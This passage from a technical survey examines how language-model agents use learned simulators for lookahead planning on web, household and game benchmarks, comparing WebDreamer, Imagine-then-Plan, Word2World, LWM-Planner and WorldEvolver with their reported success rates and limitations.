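Gu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with other simulators to test how much prediction quality mattered. With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the reactive agent on VisualWebArena and Mind2Web-Live. They then trained this model on 3.1 million web interactions, collected by a program that clicked and typed more or less at random across the web. With the trained model, Dreamer-7B, WebDreamer reached success rates of 21.9% on VisualWebArena, 35.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 24.0% on Mind2Web-Live, close to its results with GPT-4o.

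They also trained copies of Dreamer-7B on 25,000 further interactions from each VisualWebArena site. This re-grounding raised the number of completed tasks from 51 to 54. The classifieds site gained two tasks, the shop gained one, and the forum gained none. Gu and colleagues suggest that forum pages contain too much text for a small model to predict useful changes.

Making a simulator much more accurate can improve the agent that uses it only slightly. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small web simulator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for listing exactly the page elements that an action would change. The simulator's F1 score, which is high only when it predicts most of the real changes and few false ones, rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. The success rate of a web agent that used the simulator on WebArena rose only from 12.1% to 14.3%.

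Part of the explanation is that many prediction errors don't affect the choice of action. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that a simulator whose predictions are entirely wrong can still assign every action its true value, and that a tiny prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values. Average accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to whether an agent should trust a simulator's choice.

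The gains were also small for a simulator trained on much more varied data. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained theirs on about a million sequences of actions and pages, most of them from the open web. They tested one-step lookahead on MiniWoB++, a collection of short web tasks:

| Simulator | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | 64.5% |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | 65.5% |
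| WebWorld | GPT-5 | 67.5% |

In all three lookahead tests, the judge compared three imagined pages in pairs. The standard error of the 64.3% result is 1.9 percentage points, so even the largest gain may be partly chance. Replacing the judge made more difference than replacing the simulator. No test used the GPT-5 judge without a simulator, so it is unclear how much of the 67.5% depends on lookahead. A more elaborate method, tree search inside the simulator, did not help and scored 65.4%.

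Xiao and colleagues conclude that such simulators are more useful for producing training data, a use that DynaWeb and Dyna-Think develop further. They also report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic results that suit whatever action the agent proposes. This is dangerous in lookahead because the agent relies on the simulator to identify proposed actions that would fail.

### Exploited error in these agents

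None of these experiments directly measured how often an agent chose an action because of a simulator error. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions and found that 42% described things that did not exist, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% misunderstood how the page worked. In one case, the agent typed a search without deleting the old text, and the simulator still predicted the desired results. A further 24% were correct but too vague to be useful. An agent could easily make a wrong choice because of an invented product or search result, but the study didn't record how often this happened.

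Gu and colleagues came closer with an offline test that they used to select versions of Dreamer-7B. For each of 141 page states, they simulated and scored a known correct action and the incorrect ones they had collected. With GPT-4o as the simulator, at least one incorrect action scored higher than the correct one in 27 states, or 19%. The judge probably caused some of these errors, so the 19% doesn't measure exploited simulator error alone. The test also counted ties as correct, so a simulator that made every action look equally promising, as WebDreamer's did at greater depths, would get a perfect score.

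After each real action, WebDreamer has both the page it predicted and the page that loaded. This is much of the data needed to measure how strongly its search favours actions with overoptimistic predictions. Developers could compare how often predictions are overoptimistic for chosen actions and for randomly selected ones. They would need to execute some actions that WebDreamer rejected, which they could do safely on a self-hosted site.

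### Tests with newer models

WebDreamer's results come from a model that is now two generations old, so they are a poor guide to current web agents. Even with the same model, results depend heavily on the software around it. GPT-4o completed 13.1% of WebArena tasks in the comparison by Chae and colleagues and 26.6% in the one by Xiao and colleagues. That difference is larger than the gain from lookahead in any experiment on the full benchmark.

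*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks. The agents had a tutorial for each of 360 tasks, either taken from the web or written by a language model after searching the web. At each step, the agent proposed three actions and a judge chose one. In some runs, the judge also received text descriptions of imagined results. In others, it received real screenshots of what would follow, which the researchers obtained by saving the virtual computer's state, trying the action and restoring the saved state.

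| Model | No lookahead | Imagined results, 1 to 3 steps | True screenshots, 1 to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8% | 39.3–40.2% | 43.1–47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.4% | 51.5–54.0% | 57.5–58.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0% | 70.2–71.7% | 70.1–72.3% |

All these figures are for agents with tutorials and a limit of 50 steps. With the two older models, imagined results lowered success, most clearly for the smallest model. True screenshots lowered it much less or not at all. This suggests that prediction errors misled the judge, although the imagined results also differed in being written descriptions rather than images. With Qwen3.8-27B, neither kind of lookahead made much difference.

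True screenshots of the future, the best a visual simulator could produce, barely improved these agents' results over no lookahead. Nguyen and colleagues traced many of the remaining failures to the judge, which often could not determine whether a task was complete or progressing, even from the true screenshots. Lookahead did help Qwen3-VL-32B when it had no tutorial. A simulator may therefore be most useful on unfamiliar sites without instructions, but its predictions are also likely to be worst there.

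Trusting a simulator at every step can considerably lower an agent's success rate. Zhu and colleagues tested agents that call software tools, such as a booking service's programming interface. Qwen3-8B averaged 74.0% success across three benchmarks on its own and 50.7% when it always followed the simulator. Most of the drop came from one benchmark, where success fell from 76% to 22%.

Their remedy is to accept the simulator's recommendation only when

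S − B − ξ > 0

Here S is the estimated advantage of the recommended action over what the agent would otherwise do, B is a bound on the simulator's error in that comparison, and ξ allows for error in estimating S. B comes from earlier comparisons whose true outcomes were known. With this rule, average success rose to 92.0%. WebDreamer has no such threshold, so it will choose an action whose average score is 0.1 higher even if its simulator is usually wrong by more than that.

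*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from a small simulated task. An agent that looked two steps ahead with a language-model simulator scored 0, while a simple rule without lookahead scored 5.0 and random actions averaged 3.8. Looking three steps ahead with a simulator written as code scored 7.5, the same as using the task's true rules, so lookahead helped when the predictions were right. Some of the language model's failures may have been replies that the program couldn't read and treated as actions with no effect.

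Newer language models still need real observations. In Li and colleagues' retail customer-service tests, GPT-5.4 completed 5% of tasks with a single plan when its simulator worked from a fixed prompt, and 49% when the simulator could make read-only queries to the live system.

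## Imagine-then-Plan: choosing the lookahead depth at each step

WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead, and it used that depth for every action on every site. The agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) chooses how many steps to look ahead before each action, and it can choose zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested it on text simulations of household tasks, science experiments, shopping and software tools.

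### Why one fixed depth suits few tasks

On the ticket site, the right lookahead depth changes from page to page. On the fares page, the agent needs to imagine three steps ahead to see the refund rule. It needs no lookahead to type the passenger's name, because it can correct the form. With a fixed depth of three, it wastes computation on the form and relies more often on predictions built on other predictions.

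*Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak et al., 2022) gives similar examples from robotics and chess. A robot hand far from an object gains little from looking a few steps ahead, but needs careful planning once the object is within reach. In chess, lookahead helps less in the opening than in a complicated middle game.

They also analyse how much computation a fixed depth wastes. Suppose a planning program has to find its way along a row of 100 positions, with a reward only at the far end and two possible moves at each position. With one-step lookahead, each pass corrects one more position, counting back from the reward. With ten-step lookahead, each pass corrects ten, but the program examines 2^10 = 1,024 sequences from every position, or 102,400 in total. It could correct the same ten with about 2,200 sequences by looking ten steps ahead from one position, nine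 from the next and so on, and one step ahead everywhere else.

The program has to identify which positions need a deeper search. Rosenberg and colleagues do this by comparing the program's current values with the best achievable ones, or with good estimates of them, and their simulator makes no errors. A language-model agent usually has neither these reference values nor an error-free simulator. Many developers tune the depth by experiment. *WIMLE* (2026), a method for training simulated robots, is typical. It starts with one or two steps on easy tasks and eight on hard ones, then adjusts. Each task gets its own depth, but every step within a task uses the same one.

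### The untrained version

Liu and colleagues first trained a simulator for each benchmark. For ALFWorld, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to predict the next observation from the current one and an action. The training data included runs by an expert and by an early version of the agent, so it also covered the results of mistakes that an expert would not make.

In the version they call training-free, the agent itself is an unmodified language model. It repeats four steps:

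1. The model reads the task and the history so far, and writes a whole number between zero and a maximum, which is five in ALFWorld. This is the lookahead depth.
2. The agent proposes an action, the simulator predicts the result, and they continue from there for the chosen number of steps.
3. The model reads the imagined rollout and writes a short reflection on whether it shows progress, a contradiction or a missing step.
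4. The model chooses a real action, which can differ from the first imagined one. The agent executes it and reads the real observation.

Imagine-then-Plan imagines and criticizes a single course of action, so it has less opportunity to exploit simulator errors than WebDreamer, which selects the highest of many noisy scores. But errors still compound along the rollout, and the agent may follow a bad plan because a wrong prediction made it look good.

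### Training the agent to choose a depth

The trained version learns its depths in three stages. Recordings of an expert show which action the expert took, but not how far ahead an agent should look before taking it. Liu and colleagues therefore create a depth label for every recorded step:

label = the k that maximizes log p(a* | s, τ_k) − λ·k

Here a* is the expert's action, s is the current observation, τ_k is an imagined rollout of k steps, and p is the probability that the early agent assigns to a* given s and τ_k. The penalty λ discourages unnecessary lookahead. The table gives an invented example with λ = 0.2, the value Liu and colleagues list for the reinforcement-learning stage.

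| Depth | Probability of the expert's action | Log probability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.2 | −1.12 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.4 | −0.91 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.43 | 0.6 | −1.03 |

The label is two because, with this penalty, an extra step is worthwhile only if it multiplies the probability by more than 1.22, and the third step does not.

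One weakness of the labels is that the imagined rollouts follow the expert's recorded actions, so they begin with the action the agent is supposed to find. A rollout may raise that action's probability partly by revealing it. When the agent later works alone, it imagines its own actions, which may be wrong.

In the second stage, the agent learns to imitate the expert after reading a rollout of the labelled length, while a small added layer learns to predict the label from the current observation. In the third, the agent practises in the environment by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is

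r = r_env − 0.2·K − 0.01

where r_env is the environment's reward for the task and K is the number of steps the agent imagined before acting. If completing a task is worth one point, five imagined steps cancel the whole reward, so the agent has a strong reason to imagine only when it helps.

The task reward comes from the environment, so the agent gains nothing from an action that looks good only in the simulator. Real experience can therefore teach the agent when to rely on the simulator, but it doesn't correct the simulator's predictions, because Liu and colleagues keep the simulator frozen during this stage.

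The formula penalizes computation but not risk, so it doesn't encourage the agent to look further ahead before an irreversible action unless a mistake there would also make the agent fail the task.

### Results on ALFWorld

Liu and colleagues compared the untrained version with two other agents that used the same model. ReAct writes out its reasoning before each action but has no simulator. RAP uses the language model as its own simulator and searches a tree of imagined actions. They also tested agents that used a similar amount of computation to propose several actions and choose one, without imagining the results.

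| Agent, using Qwen3-8B | Success on 140 ALFWorld tasks |
|---|---|
| **Without training the agent** | |
| ReAct | 19.3% |
| RAP | 28.6% |
| Choice among several actions, no simulator | 36.4% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 41.4% |
| **With training** | |
| Imitation of the expert | 70.7% |
| Imagine-then-Plan without reinforcement learning | 71.4% |
| Choice among several actions, no simulator | 78.1% |
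| Imitation plus practice at predicting results | 82.1% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 88.6% |

The untrained version completed 58 tasks, compared with 27 for ReAct. Of the 31 extra tasks, 27 only required the agent to find one or two objects and put them somewhere. Lookahead added little on tasks that also involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object, though one might expect it to help most there because they have more stages. The untrained version completed 13 of these 68 tasks and ReAct completed 11.

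Much of the advantage over ReAct may also come from considering more than one action. The agent that chose among several actions without a simulator completed 51 tasks, only seven fewer than Imagine-then-Plan, and that difference could be due to chance. Imagine-then-Plan's prompt also lists every valid action for the model to copy from, while the published ReAct prompt only asks for a valid action.

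The trained version beat the corresponding agent without a simulator by ten percentage points, about 2.4 standard errors. Without reinforcement learning, it completed 100 tasks, one more than the plain imitation agent, so nearly all of its improvement over imitation came from that stage. Reinforcement learning trained the choices of action and depth together, so this test can't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead at the right moments.

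Its lead was smaller on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. There it completed 120 of 194 tasks of familiar kinds, compared with 117 for the next-best method.

A stronger model needs much less help. In *CoMAP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, GPT-5.4 completed 83.2% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct prompting and no training on the game. Having it imagine the result of one action before acting raised this to 86.9%.

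In these tests, a bad plan lowers the score but does no real irreversible harm, such as spending someone's money or deleting their files. An invalid action in ALFWorld returns the message "Nothing happened", and the agent can try something else. The tool-use benchmark runs on a virtual server. Liu and colleagues warn that wrong predictions could lead to unsafe actions by robots or by agents using real tools.

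### Fixed and random depths

Liu and colleagues also tested the agent with the same lookahead depth at every step. In ALFWorld, success rose until the depth reached three, then fell. The simulator's accuracy fell as depth increased, which they measured by converting each predicted and real observation into a list of simple facts and comparing the lists. Up to three steps, the agent gained more from looking further ahead than it lost to worse predictions.

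Imagine-then-Plan may benefit from more steps than WebDreamer did because its simulator was trained on the same game, which has far fewer kinds of objects and actions than the web. When Liu and colleagues replaced that simulator with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that had not been trained on ALFWorld, the untrained agent's success fell noticeably. Reinforcement learning later narrowed the gap.

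Choosing a depth at each step gave higher success than any fixed depth and used fewer tokens than deep fixed lookahead. On a token-use scale where 0 is an agent without lookahead and 1 is an agent that always uses the maximum depth, the trained version scored 0.21, the untrained version 0.25, and RAP 0.42. Lookahead still made the agent slow. The trained version took a median of 14 seconds per action, and the median time spent imagining was about 8 seconds.

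Varying the lookahead depth might help an agent even if the depths are chosen badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave a ReAct agent a random depth at each step. The untrained version of Imagine-then-Plan succeeded more often and used fewer tokens, which suggests that it chose depths better than chance. Their test of the trained version is less informative because the random-depth agent had learned only by imitation, without the reinforcement learning that produced most of the trained version's gain.

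The trained agent looked further ahead on longer tasks. This was partly because the developers set the maximum depth to eight in ScienceWorld, where tasks average 15 steps, and to five in ALFWorld, where they average eight.

Imagine-then-Plan also chooses its depth before imagining any steps, so it can't stop when a prediction starts to look doubtful. *RISE* (2026), a system for simulated driving, decides after each imagined step whether another is likely to improve the plan enough to justify the computation. If not, it stops and plans. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses an uncertainty cutoff like MACURA's, but only while training a simulator, and it never stops a rollout before the fourth step.

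*CoMAP* returns to one-step lookahead. The agent drafts an action, imagines its result, and decides whether to revise the draft. During training, real results also update the simulator. With Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 72.1% across six tests, versus 69.5% for the trained version of Imagine-then-Plan. This might suggest that updating the simulator helps more than looking further ahead.

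*Imagine-then-Plan* and *CoMAP* report different scores for the Imagine-then-Plan method. Its ALFWorld success rate is 88.57% in the original paper and 85.71% in *CoMAP*. On four of the six tests, including ALFWorld, the scores *CoMAP* reports for its own method match the original Imagine-then-Plan scores to two decimal places. If the original scores are used, the newer method has no advantage on those four tests, so the comparison does not settle which approach is better.

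### When lookahead is too short

An agent that imagines only a few steps ahead may do poorly even if it limits simulator error by checking the real result after every action. In robot-control experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, an expert needed between 16 and 53 steps to complete the tasks. With five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded 23% of the time from imagination alone and 30% when it replanned after every real step, whereas thirty-step rollouts reached 36% from imagination alone. Even with an accurate starting point, the five-step planner had to choose among sequences that all ended far from the goal, and its distance score barely distinguished them.

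Alrasheed and colleagues measured this on one task by comparing random action sequences. When the target was five steps away, the best sequence came 40% closer to it than the average sequence did. When the target was twenty steps away, the best came only 3% closer, so a small error could change which sequence was chosen. On a drawer-closing task, the five-step score wrongly ranked about three quarters of the random sequences above the expert's actions. With twenty-step rollouts, the score ranked the expert's actions above every random sequence.

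Replanning repeats this comparison up to 100 times per attempt, each time from an accurate starting point, but the comparison rarely shows which action to take.

A simulator 81 times larger predicted better but did not increase the distance at which five-step planning worked. On three tasks where the planner always failed, ten times as many candidate sequences still produced no successes in 60 attempts.

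Longer rollouts helped even without extra computation. When the agent received a real observation after every step, simulating 17 candidates 30 steps ahead gave 47% success, compared with 30% for simulating 100 candidates 5 steps ahead.

Rollouts can also be too long. Lengthening the rollout from five to thirty steps, with no further observations, lowered the planner's success at closing a door from 85% to 35%. Alrasheed and colleagues recommend extending a rollout only until it reaches the target.

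Language-model agents probably need fewer lookahead steps than the robot planner. An ALFWorld agent can go to the fridge in a single action, while a robot needs many small movements. Three steps cover more than a third of an average ALFWorld task, but five steps cover only between a tenth and a third of a robot task. A language model can also recognize progress that the robot planner's distance score misses. However, even a model that judges progress well can't compare refund rules if the rollout ends before reaching them.

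*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) describes another way to reach a distant result, using a simulator that can predict several steps in one jump. With five-step jumps, thirty steps take six predictions instead of thirty that each depend on the one before. A ticket agent could predict the refund rule from the fare without imagining the form and the payment page.

### Several imagined steps between real observations

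An agent that imagines several steps can also execute several before it looks at the environment again. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) measures how many moves an agent can execute this way in four games and control tasks. Its agent, Agima, is a single model that proposes a move, generates an image of the expected result, and uses that image to choose the next move. After executing a set number of moves, it receives a real image and starts imagining again from that image.

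One of the games is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Another is Pacman, where the player collects food while a ghost chases them. The researchers trained Agima on easier versions of the games and tested it on harder ones. In Sokoban, for example, they used two boxes in training and four in the test. They also trained an agent from the same base model to output moves without imagining the results.

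| Moves between real observations | Sokoban, with imagined images | Sokoban, without | Pacman, with imagined images | Pacman, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | Not reported | 84% | Not reported |
| 3 | 53% | 10% | 38% | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | 2% | 37% | 1% |
| 10 | 15% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| All moves in the game | 19% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Imagination partly replaced real observations, but it worked much less well over long stretches without them. Making three moves between observations did no apparent harm in Sokoban, where nothing moves unless the player moves it, but it cut success by more than half in Pacman, where the ghost moves after every turn.

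The researchers then replaced Agima's imagined images with true ones, while keeping five moves between observations. Success rose from 40% to 43% in Sokoban and from 37% to 81% in Pacman, close to the 84% Agima achieved there when it observed the game after every move. Prediction errors therefore explain most of the loss in Pacman. A ticket site resembles Pacman in this respect, because it can change while the agent is filling in a form.

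Agima also learned when to imagine more. In one version, the researchers first trained it on examples that followed a single plan and examples that compared two. They then used reinforcement learning on Sokoban, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle, without the explicit penalty for imagining that Imagine-then-Plan uses. In these tests, it received no real observation until it had executed its whole plan. Afterward, it imagined a second plan only when it predicted that the first would fail. On 400 harder puzzles, the average number of imagined moves fell from 27.8 to 22.2, while success rose from 30% to 41%.

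At least 95% of the first plans Agima rejected would have failed. It was much less reliable when it accepted a plan. It went ahead with its first plan on 277 of the 400 puzzles but solved only 164 puzzles in total, so at least 113 of those first plans failed. An agent that stops searching once a plan looks successful will look for alternatives to a plan it wrongly expects to fail, but not to one it wrongly expects to succeed.

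## Word2World: correcting a simulator with real observations

Agima executed its imagined plans in the actual game, where many that had succeeded in imagination failed. Li and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind in *From Word to World* (December 2025), also known by the name of its code, Word2World. A language-model agent carries out a whole task inside a simulator, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. Starting the simulation from real observations closed most of the gap for one agent.

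### The replay test

Li and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as simulators. The training data were recorded runs by GPT-4o: 40,000 each from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 from WebShop. TextWorld generates text adventures in which the player finds keys, opens doors and carries objects between rooms. Seven language models released in 2024 and 2025 then served as agents. The test uses four measures:

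- Real success is the share of tasks the agent completes when the environment supplies the observations.
- Simulated success is the share it completes inside the simulator, which supplies the observations and also decides whether the task is complete.
- Replay success is the share completed when the researchers run the actions from the simulation, unchanged, in the real environment.
- The consistency ratio is replay success divided by real success. At a ratio of 1, plans made in the simulator work as often as ordinary play.

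The averages for the Qwen simulator were:

| Environment | Real success | Simulated success | Replay success | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In ALFWorld, agents that saw only imagined observations did almost as well as agents that saw real ones. But Li and colleagues had given the simulator a full description of the starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards that the agent couldn't see. The simulator wouldn't have this advantage on a live website. It also had such a description in ScienceWorld, but not in TextWorld or WebShop.

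The WebShop ratio ranged from 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents succeeded less often in the simulated shop than in the real one, and replay success was close to simulated success, so the low average ratio doesn't mean that the simulator was too generous. The simulator may have made tasks harder, for example by leaving out the product the user wanted.

Single-step accuracy does not predict these ratios. The simulator reproduced 79% of WebShop observations exactly and only 71% of TextWorld's, yet plans survived replay better in TextWorld. TextWorld can describe the same room in several ways, so a description that doesn't match exactly may still be correct. Many of the WebShop errors must also have been harmless, because if errors were independent, only about 9% of ten-step rollouts would contain none, far too few to produce a ratio of 0.67.

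Training on the environment mattered more than the size of the model. With three examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly predicted 77% of observations in ALFWorld and 57% in WebShop, while the much smaller trained Qwen simulator predicted 99.9% and 79%. Adding recorded runs stopped helping after about 20,000 in the three games and about 70,000 in WebShop.

### When the simulator is too easy

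On TextWorld, two agents had a large gap between simulated and real success that doesn't show in the average. GPT-4o-mini completed 100% of the tasks inside the Qwen simulator, but only 69% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game. It completes 97% when it sees real observations as it plays. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 100% to 76%, while GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every task in both the simulator and the real game.

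Suppose an agent tries to open a locked door without using the key. If the simulator describes the next room anyway, the agent carries on and reaches the simulated goal. In the replay, the door stays shut and the remaining actions fail.

This looks more like plain error than exploitation, because exploitation requires search or training that selects the mistake. GPT-4o-mini didn't compare imagined outcomes, and nobody had trained it in this simulator. Mild selection may still have occurred, because an agent could keep trying for up to 50 turns, giving the simulator many chances to report success by mistake. Li and colleagues don't say which actions failed on replay, so it is unclear how much these repeated attempts contributed.

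Replay is also a harsher test than ordinary use, because an agent that saw the door stay shut could go back for the key, but a replayed plan can't change.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to weaker agents behaving in ways that were absent from the GPT-4o recordings used to train the simulator. They tested this in ScienceWorld with two simulators, one trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs and the other on 1,000 runs from each of four models. The mixed data raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four models. It lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the four, from 0.87 to 0.75. GPT-4o-mini's improvement also comes from few tasks, since its replay success rose only from 6% to 10%.

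*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the TextWorld gap with other agents. Qwen3-8B completed 100% of tasks in the simulator and 64.5% on replay in the real game. The larger Qwen3-32B completed 100% and 49%, even though it played better than Qwen3-8B with real observations. Weak play therefore can't fully explain the gap, and how far an agent's habits differ from GPT-4o's may matter more. For the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the simulator reported success on 85 of 200 tasks, all of which failed in the real game.

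An agent that searches or trains in such a lenient simulator could end up exploiting the simulator's errors. GPT-4o-mini already has a perfect score there, so training would provide no signal to correct the 31% of runs that fail in the real game. A search over many plans would have more chances than a single run to find a plan that succeeds only in the simulator.

### Starting from real search results

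Li and colleagues trace most of the WebShop error to search results, which depend on a catalogue whose contents the simulator has to guess. If an agent chooses an invented product in the simulated shop, the click can't be replayed in the real one because the product isn't there. The tool-use data contain a similar case, in which the simulator answered a request for the identification codes of Japanese banks with a correctly formatted list of invented banks and codes.

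Starting the simulated runs from real search results raised GPT-4o's consistency ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. GPT-4o completes 29% of WebShop tasks with real observations, so its replay success must have risen from 17% to nearly 29%. The simulator still had to predict the product pages, the options and the checkout. Li and colleagues also had agents simulate the checkout as a check before buying.

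Most of the harmful error therefore came from one kind of page, which an agent can load from the real site without changing anything. An agent booking train tickets could similarly run a real search for trains and simulate only the steps that follow. This would prevent it from choosing a train that doesn't exist, though the simulated steps might still include a false refund rule.

Li and colleagues report this result for only one agent. A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that the same tasks succeed in both settings. In a WebShop test by Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B completed 29 of 200 tasks with real observations and 24 on replay, a ratio of 0.83, but only 10 tasks succeeded in both settings. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer a pairwise consistency ratio, the share of tasks completed with real observations that also succeed on replay. Here it was 10/29, or 0.34.

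### Training the simulator to preserve decisions

A simulated shop page can be almost entirely right and still useless if it omits the product the user wants. Huang and colleagues compared pages that lacked the target product with pages that lacked only irrelevant content. The pages without the target scored higher on a standard word-overlap measure, at 0.96 against 0.80.

They therefore trained the simulator for behaviour consistency, meaning that an agent should make the same decision on the predicted page as on the real one. Their reward for a prediction is

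r = −| ℓ(a\* | predicted page) − ℓ(a\* | real page) |

Here a\* is the action GPT-4o took next in the recorded run, and ℓ is the average log probability per token that a fixed reference model, Qwen3-8B, assigns to that action. Suppose ℓ is −0.2 for clicking the right product on the real page and −2.5 on a predicted page that omits it. The reward is then −2.3, while a perfect match would give zero. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalizes a predicted page that makes the right action more likely than the real page does, for example by omitting a plausible alternative.

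This training, which started from the Word2World simulator, raised the pairwise ratio in WebShop from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, and from 0.73 to 0.74 for GPT-5. The gain for Qwen3-8B amounts to four tasks. In TextWorld, the false successes of Qwen3-0.6B fell from 85 to 19. The simulator remained far too easy for Qwen3-32B, which completed 99.5% of tasks in simulation but 52% on replay.

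The extra training did little for lookahead, since the original simulator, though imperfect, was already good enough to improve many choices. When Qwen3-8B simulated several candidate actions at each step in WebShop and chose the best, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 24.0% with the original simulator and to 25.5% with the retrained one.

### Storing facts after each episode

Behaviour-consistency training uses recorded runs and ends before the agent starts work. An agent can also correct its simulator while in use, without changing any weights. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, do this with LWM-Planner, an agent that attempts a task repeatedly and carries short written facts from one attempt, or episode, to the next:

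1. During an episode, a language model proposes actions, imagines their results a few steps ahead, and estimates the value of the states they lead to. The agent executes the action with the highest value and plans again.
2. After the episode, the model reads the full record and writes facts that would have improved its predictions, such as the position of a hole in the ice.
3. The simulator predicts the steps of the finished episode again with each proposed fact in its prompt. LWM-Planner keeps the fact only if the prediction error falls.
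4. The accepted facts go into the prompts for proposing, simulating and evaluating actions. LWM-Planner discards a fact if observations in the next episode contradict it.

Holt and colleagues tested the agent on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, on CrafterMini, where the player gathers materials to make a tool, and on three ALFWorld tasks. Each agent had 300 real actions in each environment and was scored on total reward. The comparison agents had only the facts, only lookahead, or neither.

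| Agent | FrozenLake | CrafterMini | ALFWorld (range over three tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lookahead (LWM-Planner) | 31.8 | 150.3 | 19.5 to 22.9 |
| Facts only | 20.2 | 149.7 | 4.7 to 15.5 |
| Lookahead only (Tree-of-Thought) | −56.2 | 51.4 | 1.0 to 5.2 |
| Neither (ReAct) | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.5 to 12.8 |

In FrozenLake and CrafterMini, the facts account for nearly all of the benefit. In ALFWorld, they didn't reliably help by themselves. The agent with both facts and lookahead scored highest on all three tasks. Tree-of-Thought, which looks ahead without the facts, did worse than no lookahead in CrafterMini and ALFWorld. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because Tree-of-Thought also differs from LWM-Planner in other ways and scores vary a lot between runs. The results still suggest that lookahead becomes more useful once real experience has corrected the predictions.

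LWM-Planner uses fresh feedback from the environment, but it writes its facts only when an episode ends. In FrozenLake, it learns where a hole is by falling in, which ends the episode. This is acceptable in a game that restarts, but a ticket-buying agent that learned this way would discover the refund rule only after buying the wrong ticket.

The test for keeping a fact is also weak because it uses the same episode that suggested the fact, so a coincidence can pass as a fact. Holt and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic and leave checks in the environment to future work.

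### Revising the simulator after every action

In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct the simulator after each real action. Their system, WorldEvolver, starts with an empty memory and leaves all weights unchanged.

The agent first drafts an action. WorldEvolver finds past actions with similar wording and gives the simulator their real results as examples. The simulator then predicts what the drafted action would do, and the prediction gets a confidence score based on the probabilities of its words. If the score is high enough, the agent sees the prediction and can change its action. Otherwise the agent decides without seeing it.

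After the agent acts, WorldEvolver stores the real result. It also breaks the predicted and real observations into simple statements, such as "fridge 1 is open", and compares them. When they differ, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake. The rule gains or loses weight as later observations support or contradict it, and WorldEvolver stops using it if its weight falls to zero.

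With Google's open model Gemma-4-26B, these memories raised the share of predictions that matched exactly from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. Most of the gain came from the stored results, since rules alone reached only 7.5% and 2.7%.

The agents' success changed much less. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent five attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They used two prompting methods, ReAct and ReflAct. ReflAct asks the agent to compare its current state with its goal.

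| Agent | ALFWorld, no simulator | ALFWorld, WorldEvolver | ScienceWorld, no simulator | ScienceWorld, WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 23.9% | 26.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 26.1% | 27.6% | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.3% | 50.7% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

The largest gain is seven tasks out of 90. For GPT-5.4-mini, the confidence intervals with and without the simulator overlap in all four comparisons.

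Hiding low-confidence predictions raised success in all eight comparisons, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Word probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence, but here they helped remove some harmful predictions.

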